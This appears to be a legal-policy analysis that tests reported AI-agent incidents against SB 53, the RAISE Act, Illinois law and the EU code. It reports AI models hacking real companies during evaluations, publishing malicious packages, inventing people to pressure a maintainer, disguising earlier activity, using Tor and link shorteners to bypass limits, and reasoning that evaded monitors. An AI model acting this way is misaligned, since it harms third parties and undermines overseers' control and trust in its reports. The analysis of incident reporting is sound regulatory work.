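| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | No details published |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Copied credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 systems ran it, and Claude used one security company's credentials to enter its database |
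| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. It ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent targeted real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of them, out of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the agent in the other.

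In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it thought several cases had come close to causing harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of milder behavior. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

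### A false tip is not a cyberattack

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police tip on July 18 while inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, saying it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

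A tip form is meant to receive messages from strangers, and Claude gained no access through it that the public lacks. Using it this way isn't a cyberattack even in the everyday sense, although flooding the site with false tips until it failed might be. Lying to the police can be a crime, but the only crimes the statutes list are murder, assault, extortion and theft. The model may also be too small for the statutes to cover. Anthropic places Haiku 4.5 in its "small, fast model class" and has published no figure that would show whether its training took more than 10^26 operations.

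Two of the other October behaviors come closer. Running commands on someone else's server through a flaw is a cyberattack, even if the flaw is basic. Getting data without paying the fee is arguably theft, since the laws include intangible property, though the sums were presumably tiny.

The four intrusions are easier to classify as attacks. Even lawyers who use the word only for operations that damage something would apply it to deleting a company's records. The attempt on the open-source project failed, but people ordinarily call a failed attack an attack, and the definition of catastrophic risk depends on what could foreseeably happen.

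These cases also fit the autonomy element at least as well as the Hugging Face intrusion did. Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each of Anthropic's runs, and nobody at the company noticed for weeks or months. AISI had not set up live monitoring of its evaluation. Its security team noticed the problem on July 28, three days after the behavior began, because an agent was sending data through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

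### Whether it matters what Claude believed

Claude often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were part of the simulation. This probably makes no difference under the cyberattack entry, because its text doesn't require any particular state of mind. It could matter under the theft entry, which covers conduct that would be theft if a human did it, because a person who honestly believed a real database was a training prop would lack the intent that theft requires.

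In July Anthropic relied heavily on this false belief when it described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's statements. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let Claude continue. In the PyPI case, for example, Claude treated the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged the environment.

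AISI reached a similar view by experiment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. It attacked in every sample. Yet when they asked it directly about such an attack, it mostly answered that this would harm a real person and was out of scope. A human who gave that answer and then attacked anyway would have trouble claiming that the attack was an honest mistake.

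### An evaluator as the model's user

Neither law defines the "user" whose control a model can evade under the evasion element. AISI was a user in the ordinary sense, because it gave Mythos 5 its task, ran the model on its own machines and could switch it off. Nothing in either law requires a user to be a customer, though one could object that the word suggests a commercial relationship, which an evaluator stands outside. It would also be odd to count a criminal who runs a model as its user but not a government laboratory that does the same.

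It is much less clear that Mythos 5 evaded UK AISI's control. AISI wrote that the agents did not escape from a sandbox, and that none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone. Claude did use Tor to get past some of GitHub's restrictions, but GitHub was neither the developer nor the user. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

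A model that goes beyond the unwritten limits of its task exceeds its instructions more than it evades its user's control. The argument for evasion is that these limits still bind the model, just as a locksmith testing the doors of one building knows not to break into the house next door. It is reasonable to expect the same of a model, but AI models exceed instructions very often. If that were enough to count as evasion, the evasion element would cover a chatbot that writes a longer answer than its user wanted.

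Had the July attack followed an explicit instruction not to attack, AISI could have said fairly confidently that the model evaded its user's control. Järviniemi and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a section to the model's summary that told it not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They point out that such limits usually come in a prompt, not a summary, so the rate may differ in practice.

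The four intrusions by Claude models fail the evasion element for a similar reason. Claude was told that it had no internet access, which described its environment but did not forbid it from going online, and the connection was open. Claude's use of link shorteners to get around a limit on its own tool may fit the element best of everything Anthropic disclosed, but it was also among the least harmful behaviors.

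### Testing, development and internal use

Anthropic's own tests still count as development and use, although access given mainly for evaluation is not deployment. Running the models before release to find out what they could do was development. Anthropic was also using the models, even though Irregular had built the test environment.

AISI's test is harder to classify. It doesn't naturally count as "use", because the definition concerns the *developer's* use and the user here was AISI. "Development" fits better if an outside test helps the developer decide on safeguards or release. SB 53 supports this reading. It requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so it evidently treats outside testing as part of a developer's own work.

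However, AISI ran this exercise to compare an existing test network with a new one, so Anthropic could argue that the test served AISI's purposes and was not part of Claude's development. But the less the exercise had to do with evaluating Claude, the weaker the case for applying the evaluation exception, and without that exception the access counts as deployment. Anthropic would struggle to argue that the test was evaluation for the purposes of the exception but not part of Claude's development.

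The question matters more for reporting than for risk. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. Supplying the model to those organizations is deployment, and the behavior AISI saw is evidence of what the model might do when they use it. California's reporting duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier model, with no exception for incidents in another organization's laboratory.

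When an Anthropic employee gives Claude a task, Anthropic is both developer and user, so under the evasion element, evading the developer's control also means evading the user's. Anthropic's regular summaries to California of risks from internal use also cover the employee's work, but probably not AISI's test, which was not internal to Anthropic. The state might therefore receive an assessment of Claude getting around a paywall but not of Claude inventing people to push malware, unless Anthropic covers the second elsewhere.

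### Deceiving a maintainer, the police or an evaluator

Mythos 5's behavior in AISI's test is the clearest case of deception among these incidents. The deception category still excludes it because Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer and others on GitHub, not Anthropic. The category excludes the police tip for the same reason.

Deceiving AISI would not have been enough either, because the deception category mentions only the developer, while the evasion element also mentions the user. A model that hid a dangerous ability from every outside evaluator would fall outside the category, unless one argued that it had deceived the developer through them. That argument has some force where the developer relies on the evaluator's results, but it doesn't apply to this incident, since nothing suggests that Claude tried to fool AISI.

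Anthropic's September findings on the PyPI intrusion come closer. New monitoring software that the company ran over the records missed the intrusion because Claude's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Tests of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

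That somewhat resembles deceiving a developer's monitors, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and the monitors were not running at the time. "Deceptive techniques" also suggests a method for misleading somebody, and reasoning biased towards finishing a task can mislead a monitor without being such a method. The answer would change if later evidence showed that Claude wrote its reasoning to mislead the monitor.

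### How large the loss could have been

No one has published a loss figure for any of the intrusions, and nobody was hurt. As with OpenAI, the duty to report would therefore depend on the broad reading of "materialization" and on a real prospect of a billion-dollar loss.

Fifteen systems ran the PyPI package in about an hour, before PyPI's automatic defenses removed it. At that rate, it would have taken about four weeks to reach 10,000 systems, and losses would have had to average $100,000 per system to total $1 billion. Few people had reason to install the package, because no real software used its name. Malicious code in a widely used project could spread much faster. Mythos 5 attempted that kind of attack in AISI's test, although AISI has not named the project or said how many people use it.

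### When the reporting period starts

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude sent it, far longer than the 15 days California allows for reporting or the 72 hours New York allows, but neither deadline is counted from the date of the event.

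California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic learned of the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If so, at least 62 of the 81 days passed before discovery, leaving at most 19 before the call to the police. If the tip had been reportable and Anthropic had taken 19 days to tell the state, it would have missed the deadline.

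The table applies both deadlines to each event as if it were a critical safety incident and New York's law were already in force.

| Event | When Anthropic learned of it | California deadline | New York deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 intrusion, January | August; day not published | August 16 to September 15 | August 4 to September 3 |
| Three other intrusions, from April | July 24 | August 8 | July 27 |
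| AISI incident, July 25–28 | July 28 to August 4 | August 12 to 19 | July 31 to August 7 |
| Police tip, July 18 | September 19 to October 7 | October 4 to 22 | September 22 to October 10 |

Anthropic knew about the AISI incident by August 4 at the latest, when Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted its response. Anthropic's period does not start on the day AISI noticed the incident, because AISI is not the developer and has no duty under either law.

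Under New York's trigger, the reporting period for the three intrusions could start slightly earlier. Anthropic saw on July 23 that Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests that day. It identified the intrusions on July 24. Possible internet access is probably not enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, but if it were, a company could lose about a third of the 72-hour limit before it identified the intrusions.

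The larger problem is that Anthropic had held records of the January intrusion for about seven months. SB 53's wording more naturally means actual discovery, but a court might decide that a company "discovers" what it would have found by looking. California courts apply a similar rule to time limits for lawsuits, which can start when a person has reason to suspect a wrong. That rule, however, is meant to keep injured people from suing too late. New York's legislators deliberately set an earlier trigger, but even that requires the developer to have learned the facts.

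A company that seldom checks its records therefore gets more time than one that checks them every night. SB 53 counters this only indirectly. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but each company decides how much to promise.

### Near misses under the EU code

The EU code's cyber offence risk covers the four intrusions and AISI's incident, and its loss-of-control risk is also relevant. AISI's incident led to none of the outcomes in Article 3(49), so on the narrower reading Anthropic did not have to report it. The incident was a clear near miss, because only the maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out of the project.

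The case for calling the Opus 4.7 and PyPI intrusions serious incidents is somewhat stronger. Claude deleted records and copied user data, but no one has published enough to show serious harm to property or a breach of data-protection law. On the wider reading, they were serious cybersecurity breaches, and an initial report was due by July 29, the day before Anthropic's public post. If they were not serious incidents, they were near misses. The exemption for research before release may protect Anthropic, since these were pre-release tests, and the Commission will have to consider that if it opens its planned investigation.

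The police tip is probably not even a near miss. The site's spam filter stopped it, and it could have led to a listed outcome only if the police had believed it and acted on it in a way that seriously harmed someone.

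## Past cyberattacks that cost more than a billion dollars

None of the intrusions by AI agents has a published loss close to $1 billion. Hackers without AI agents have caused losses on that scale several times, including with NotPetya in 2017 and the attacks on Change Healthcare in 2024 and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in 2025. These three cases show what such a loss consists of and how much of it might count as "damage to, or loss of, property".

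### Three attacks and their estimates

NotPetya was destructive software that the US and British governments attribute to the Russian military. Its makers aimed it at Ukraine, but within hours it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, and made their data unreadable. Breached.Company, a cybersecurity blog, calls its $10 billion in damage the global record. That figure comes from a White House assessment, which former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The White House published no breakdown, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

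Change Healthcare processes insurance claims for much of the American health system. After criminals broke in, its parent company, UnitedHealth, disconnected Change's systems, and many hospitals and pharmacies could not bill insurers for weeks. Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) also shut down its own systems when it discovered an intrusion, and its factories began to restart on October 8, about five weeks later. The best estimate of the damage from the JLR attack is from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British nonprofit that measures the cost of cyberattacks.

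| Attack | Estimate | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Over $10 billion | White House | Total damage worldwide |
| Change Healthcare | About $3.1 billion | UnitedHealth | Its own costs in 2024: $2.2 billion for the response and $0.9 billion in lost business |
| JLR | £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion) | CMC | British losses at JLR, its suppliers, dealers and other businesses |

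The CMC gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to BusinessCloud. The insurance industry funds the CMC, according to DW, but it isn't obvious whether insurers would prefer a high or a low estimate, since a high one helps to sell policies and a low one is better for an insurer that has to pay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* praised the CMC for describing in detail how it reached its number.

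None of the three attacks is known to have involved a frontier model, so all three fail the first test in the state laws. NotPetya came years before anyone trained a model with 10^26 operations. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the JLR attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose collective of human hackers. The AI-run intrusions did involve a frontier model, but they did not reach the scale of these attacks.

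NotPetya also caused losses of this size without a person guiding each step. Once released, it copied itself from machine to machine and even hit companies in Russia. An AI agent could similarly do far more damage than its operator intended.

If an AI model had written NotPetya for its makers, however, the attack might still not have met the autonomy element, because the software that spread unsupervised was ordinary code, like the FortiGate attackers' scripts. The element would apply much more clearly if an AI agent had released the software on its own initiative.

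### Whether lost business is lost property

Repair costs are the easiest losses to classify. They should include the cost of restoring corrupted data as well as replacing ruined computers, because intangible property also counts. A ransom should count too, because the victim has lost money, which is property.

Lost sales are harder to classify as property loss. A company expects to earn next month's profit but does not own it yet, and courts often distinguish property damage from purely economic loss. In 2019, California's Supreme Court considered negligence claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes. The court ruled that the businesses could not recover their lost income because the leak had not damaged their property or injured them. The ruling concerned who can sue and did not interpret SB 53, but it shows that California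 lawyers would not automatically call lost income a property loss.

When someone's own property is out of use, the loss can include lost income. If a driver wrecks a taxi, its owner can usually claim both the repair bill and the fares lost during repairs. The owner of a factory that cannot run because its computers are down is in much the same position. Property insurance often covers both the damage and the business lost because of it. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers after NotPetya, and the insurers mainly argued that the attack was an act of war, not that computer data wasn't property.

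The drafting history gives some support to both a narrow and a broad reading of the definition. In July 2025 the bill's definition of catastrophic risk referred to "damage to rights in money or property", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. "Rights in money" could have included sums that customers already owed, though probably not sales a company hoped to make. Legislators removed those words, which favors a narrower reading, but they also added "loss of", which can describe property that is intact but unusable.

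The exclusion for lost equity value, which New York repeats in *SECTION 1423 Loss of equity* (New York State Senate, 2026), slightly favors counting lost profits. A share price reflects expected profits, so the exclusion prevents much of the same loss from being counted twice, once as the company's lost profit and again as the fall in its shares. But the exclusion would also make sense in a law that ignored lost profits, since shares are themselves property. The instruction in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) to construe the law liberally also favors counting lost profits.

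Harm to third parties is the least likely to count as loss of property. A supplier that sells fewer car seats because JLR has stopped building cars still has its machines, data and stock, so its loss resembles that of the businesses near the gas leak. A supplier that goes bankrupt or permanently loses its customers might be an exception, because California's Civil Code lists the goodwill of a business among the things a person can own.

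There are therefore three plausible ways to count an attack's losses. The first includes only repairs, replacements and any ransom. The second adds the profit a victim loses because its own property is out of action. The third also adds the losses of suppliers and customers. The second seems best, because it gives the words "loss of" a meaning of their own without treating every missed sale in the economy as a property loss.

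### How JLR's losses could fall below the threshold

JLR's accounts allow a rough comparison. JLR (2025) reported £196 million of costs related to the attack for the quarter ending in September, and JLR (2026) reported another £64 million for the next quarter, a total of £260 million. The company did not itemize these costs, so some may not be for repairs. National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers* reports that the CMC attributed more than half of its £1.9 billion estimate to JLR itself, including lost earnings and recovery costs. The table uses exactly half of that estimate, converted at the exchange rate implied by Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, which put £1.9 billion at $2.55 billion.

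| Reading | Loss counted | Amount | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | JLR's reported costs, at most | £260 million ($349 million) | 35% |
| Loss of use | JLR's half of the CMC estimate | £950 million ($1.28 billion) | 128% |
| All losses | The whole CMC estimate | £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion) | 255% |

If the definition covers only repair costs, the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the most expensive cyberattack in British history, would reach barely a third of the threshold. Lost manufacturing output made up the vast majority of the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate, and the attack apparently did little lasting damage to the company's factories.

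The loss-of-use figure passes the threshold by a fairly small margin, and JLR may have made up some of the loss later. In JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), finance chief Richard Molyneux wrote that dealers had sold from stock and the order book had grown during the stoppage, so the company could later recover some of the impact. If JLR recovered a quarter of a £950 million loss, the remainder would be about $956 million, just under the threshold. But the CMC may already have allowed for some of this recovery, and JLR's true share was more than half.

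It also should not matter much that JLR chose to turn its systems off, though a developer could raise this as an objection. Shutting down is a normal response to a break-in, and a company that leaves infected systems running may suffer a larger loss. In a concert hall operator's insurance case, California's Supreme Court held in 2024 that the coronavirus on a building's surfaces generally was not "direct physical loss or damage". But SB 53 omits the words "direct" and "physical", so a company that could not safely use its computers has a better argument under the statute than the operator had under its policy.

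JLR's annual profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but this fall is not a good measure of the damage from the attack, because JLR (2026) also blamed US tariffs, competition in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models. The £1.5 billion loan that the British government guaranteed after the attack should not be counted either, because it is not a loss. JLR still had not drawn on it at the end of March 2026.

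NotPetya probably passes the $1 billion threshold on any of the readings, since repairs would need to be only slightly more than 10% of the White House figure. Change Healthcare is a closer case if only repairs count. UnitedHealth's $2.2 billion of response costs included extra medical spending after its insurance arm suspended some checks on care, so the attack would pass only if repairs made up more than about 45% of that sum. Late payments to hospitals are mostly not losses, because a hospital paid two months late loses only the use of the money for that time. Borrowing $1 billion for two months at 8% a year costs about $13 million.

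The Change Healthcare attack might also have met the harm threshold through injuries. Fifty-one serious injuries would be enough, even if the attack had cost very little. Nearly three-quarters of the hospitals that answered an American Hospital Association survey in March 2024 reported a direct effect on patient care. But no one has published a count of patients the attack killed or seriously injured, and tracing one patient's decline to a delayed authorization would be difficult.

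### An AI attack that would qualify

Suppose that in March 2027, when both state laws are in force, a criminal tells an AI agent to shut down a carmaker and demand money, then leaves it running without checking on it again. The agent breaks into the company and stops its factories for five weeks, causing losses equal to JLR's. The agent runs on a model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and that a large developer sells to customers in California and New York.

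| Test | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model and developer | The model is above 10^26 operations and on sale in both states | Met |
| Listed conduct | The agent carries out a cyberattack that nobody supervises | Met |
| Material contribution | The agent does nearly all of the work | Met |
| Harm threshold | $349 million, $1.28 billion or $2.55 billion, depending on the reading | Probably met |
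| Single-incident element | All the losses come from one break-in at one company | Met |
| Exclusions | The harm comes from what the agent did, not from public information it supplied | None applies |

This is about as clear an example as the definition allows, but whether it meets the harm threshold still depends on whether lost business counts. If only repairs count, repair costs would have to be almost three times as high to meet it. On the other two readings, a catastrophic risk has materialized, even in the narrow sense of "materialized", and the developer has to report the incident to both states. SB 53 doesn't make the developer pay for the carmaker's losses. Its penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million, or about 0.04% of the $2.55 billion.

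The report might also come late. If the losses built up evenly over five weeks, they would pass $1 billion near the end of the second week on the all-losses reading, at about $510 million a week, and after almost four weeks on the loss-of-use reading. If a catastrophic risk materializes only once the losses pass the threshold, California's 15-day period could not start before then, and the state might not hear from the developer until a month or more after the factories stopped. If the carmaker restarted after one week, the developer might have nothing to report, even though its model had behaved the same way.

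### Changing one fact at a time

*A person approves the final step.* The agent breaks in and prepares the shutdown. The criminal reads its summary, considers the likely ransom and tells it to proceed. The losses are identical, but the autonomy element probably isn't met because a person decided on the act that caused them. The evasion element isn't met either, because the agent is doing what its user wants. So the attack probably no longer fits the definition, and the developer probably has no incident to report.

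The result would change back if the approval were a formality, for example if the criminal had set a program to approve every request. It would probably also change back if he had approved only the theft of some files and the agent stopped the factories anyway, because nobody would have supervised the act that did the damage. If he had expressly told the agent to leave the factories alone, the evasion element might also be met.

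*The losses fall on unrelated firms in separate attacks.* The criminal again leaves the agent to work alone, but it breaks into 100 companies and costs each of them $25.5 million, so the total is still $2.55 billion. However, each break-in is probably a separate incident that causes only 2.55% of the threshold loss. The attacks would then not meet the single-incident element, even though the agent needed less supervision per victim than before.

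The result would probably change back if the 100 firms all relied on one software supplier and the agent disabled them through a single break-in at that supplier. Under the loss-of-use reading, their losses would count in full because each firm would have lost the use of its own systems. JLR's shutdown affected more than 5,000 organizations, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), but its suppliers mostly lost a customer rather than the use of their own systems.

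All of these versions would be examples of cyber offence under the EU code, because neither change matters there. It is less certain whether the provider would have had to report a serious incident. Article 3(49) does not include lost profit among its outcomes, and a carmaker is unlikely to be critical infrastructure, so the provider would again have to decide whether an intact but idle factory has suffered serious harm to property.

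## Other legal definitions applied to the same incidents

Under current California and New York law, GTG-1002's espionage campaign is probably not a critical safety incident, and the status of the Hugging Face intrusion depends on disputed wording. Lawmakers and companies have written several other definitions, some of which lead to different conclusions on the same facts. None bound either company at the time.

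### New York's first RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The original text required developers to report any "safety incident" within 72 hours. According to the National Law Review, the term meant a known case of critical harm, or an event of one of four kinds that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Developers had to report an event of these four kinds even if it had hurt nobody and cost nothing.

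| Kind of event | GTG-1002's campaign | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| A model autonomously does something no user requested | Mostly no, because Claude did what its operators wanted | Yes, because nobody requested the attack |
| Theft, malicious use or escape of model weights, or unauthorized access to them | No, because the attackers never had the weights | No sign of it |
| Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | Arguable, because Claude's training to refuse such work failed | Yes, because the agents got out of an isolated network |
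| Unauthorized use of a model | Probably yes | Doubtful, because OpenAI was running its own models |

Anthropic prohibits malicious hacking with its models, so GTG-1002's use of Claude was unauthorized in the everyday sense. Anthropic could argue that it was authorized because the operators had ordinary customer accounts. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about the federal law against hacking in 2021. It ruled that a police officer who took money to search a license-plate database had not exceeded his authorized access, because his job entitled him to use the database. But that law concerns *access* to a computer, while New York's bill referred to *use* of a model, which more naturally takes the user's purpose into account.

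OpenAI could argue only weakly that its agents were doing what a user had requested. The company had told them to solve hacking exercises, but the exercises did not include Hugging Face. The failure of OpenAI's network controls would have been enough to meet the definition anyway.

It is harder to tell whether each event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Unless weapons of mass destruction were involved, the harm had to come from a model committing a crime with "limited human intervention", as *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) summarizes it. GTG-1002's campaign is fairly good evidence that such crimes had become more likely, but weaker evidence that one could cause $1 billion in damage.

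Anthropic would also have had a defense that SB 53 does not provide. Under the first RAISE Act, harm by an "intervening human actor" counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and someone could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Anthropic could argue that espionage is a possible but not probable consequence of selling a coding agent. OpenAI would not have had this defense, because no human attacker came between its agents and Hugging Face. It is therefore arguable whether the espionage campaign meets this definition, but the Hugging Face intrusion very probably does.

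For these two incidents, the requirement of demonstrable evidence seems to set a lower bar for reporting than California's law does, although Gluck thought it set a higher one. Three of California's four categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires the model to deceive its developer.

The original act covered fewer models. A frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The exception was a model trained on the outputs of a stronger one, known as distillation, which qualified if it cost more than $5 million. Outsiders can seldom check these figures. The maximum penalties were ten times the present ones, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

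### SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft of SB 53

The first three kinds of incident are nearly the same in New York's definition and SB 1047's, so New York's drafters probably borrowed from SB 1047. SB 1047's fourth kind was narrower, covering unauthorized use of a model only if the use caused or materially enabled critical harm. GTG-1002's campaign is not known to have done either, so under SB 1047 the most plausible reason for Anthropic to report it would have been a failure of controls.

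SB 1047's definition of critical harm was easier to meet. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* summarizes it as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from related incidents. That is half the present figure, and losses from several linked break-ins could count together. Attacks on critical infrastructure also counted, whether or not the AI acted autonomously. GTG-1002's choice of targets is stronger evidence of the risk of that sort of harm than of an unsupervised attack.

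For OpenAI's agents, the more relevant harm was crime by a model. An early version of SB 1047 set the same $500 million figure for damage from a model's autonomous crimes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. OpenAI could have denied that the intrusion increased this risk, but that objection is weaker here than under SB 53's deception category, which requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increase. Under SB 1047, the state could have relied on the whole event. A developer would have had 72 hours to notify the attorney general, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

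The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had no autonomy element in its cyberattack provision, so GTG-1002's human oversight would not have mattered, but the dispute over "materialization" would have remained. OpenAI, however, would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because property damage from a loss of control was then enough to require a report.

That month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a fifth kind of critical safety incident, which Senator Wiener accepted. A developer would have had to report the first time a model reached a danger threshold in the developer's own safety protocol. This was the clearest early-warning rule in any of the drafts, because it depended on test results and not on anything going wrong. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking in 2025, so GTG-1002's campaign would not have triggered it. OpenAI had such thresholds, but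 it would have had to report only if one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion was the first to reach one. A company could also have avoided reporting by setting its thresholds high or not setting any.

By September, legislators had removed the fifth kind from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

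### Illinois follows California

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face five days later, and the law does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The firm lists fraud among the crimes covered, but the act itself lists only theft by false pretense.

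The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also repeats California's four kinds of critical safety incident, so it would cover neither incident that California's law misses. It sets a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and requires developers to send each report to the attorney general as well as the state's emergency agency.

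Its more important addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with its published framework, including its process for identifying critical safety incidents. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June 2026 without passing them on. But the audit covers the act's section on frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would not necessarily check whether a company had failed to report an incident.

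### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Carnegie propose

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework written mainly for the federal government. It defines a critical safety incident as SB 53 does, except that a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or malicious changes to them, even if nobody was injured. Loss of control would still be reportable only if there was a death or bodily injury, and the wording on deception is unchanged.

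This would newly cover the theft of a frontier model, but neither of the two incidents, since neither is known to have involved stolen weights. Anthropic wrote the framework a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it was not a response to that incident.

The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold, so it would be much more likely to cover the Claude model GTG-1002 used. It would also require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months on four subjects, including "offensive cyber operations". That phrase does not require the model to act alone, so GTG-1002's campaign would be relevant to the published report even though Anthropic would not have to report it as an incident.

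In August 2026, OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by asking California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

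The Hugging Face intrusion clearly meets this definition, because the agents broke into a third party's systems and copied private code. The important change is the word "could", which removes the need for an injury or a billion-dollar loss. Extending the law to unreleased models would matter less, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already includes risks from developing and using a model. However, OpenAI describes a duty to monitor, and legislators would have to add a requirement that developers report what they find.

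The definition would still not cover GTG-1002's campaign. Claude did what the definition describes, but it was a released product, not a model in training or evaluation. Covering an intrusion by a model in a laboratory but not the same intrusion by a model on sale would be strange. Legislators could fix this by applying OpenAI's wording to every frontier model, which would cover both incidents.

The wording has two other gaps. An agent that wiped a hospital's servers without reading anything might not have compromised confidential information, although this could do far more damage than a theft. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software service in June and July would not count because the service did not belong to a third party.

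*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how California should carry out SB 53, recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents such as unauthorized access to outside databases to become more frequent and more serious. Their summary presents the recommendation as a goal and offers no replacement definition, so it would not by itself bring either incident under SB 53. The report could still influence the state's choices, because one of the writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

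It is unclear whether anyone has introduced a bill to amend SB 53 along these lines. Constantin describes only a request, which OpenAI published on August 21, 2026, ten days before the California legislature's deadline to pass bills that year. A late amendment was possible, but one that closed the gap in 2026 seems unlikely, because Wiener was still describing the gap as a mistake in September and Ziosi and colleagues were still calling for better incident reporting in November. The next legislative session opens on December 7.

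### How high the threshold should be

The argument for a high threshold starts with the law's purpose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2025 that the thresholds of mass casualties and $1 billion would capture "only the most dire situations". Other laws already cover ordinary intrusions, including laws that require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen. California's Office of Emergency Services takes a similar view of SB 53.

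The committee's position was more mixed than that quotation suggests. When it praised the high threshold for *risks*, the bill still had a broad list of *incidents*, and the committee was proposing to add another incident to it. Lawmakers can restrict a law to catastrophic risks and still want reports of much smaller events that reveal those risks.

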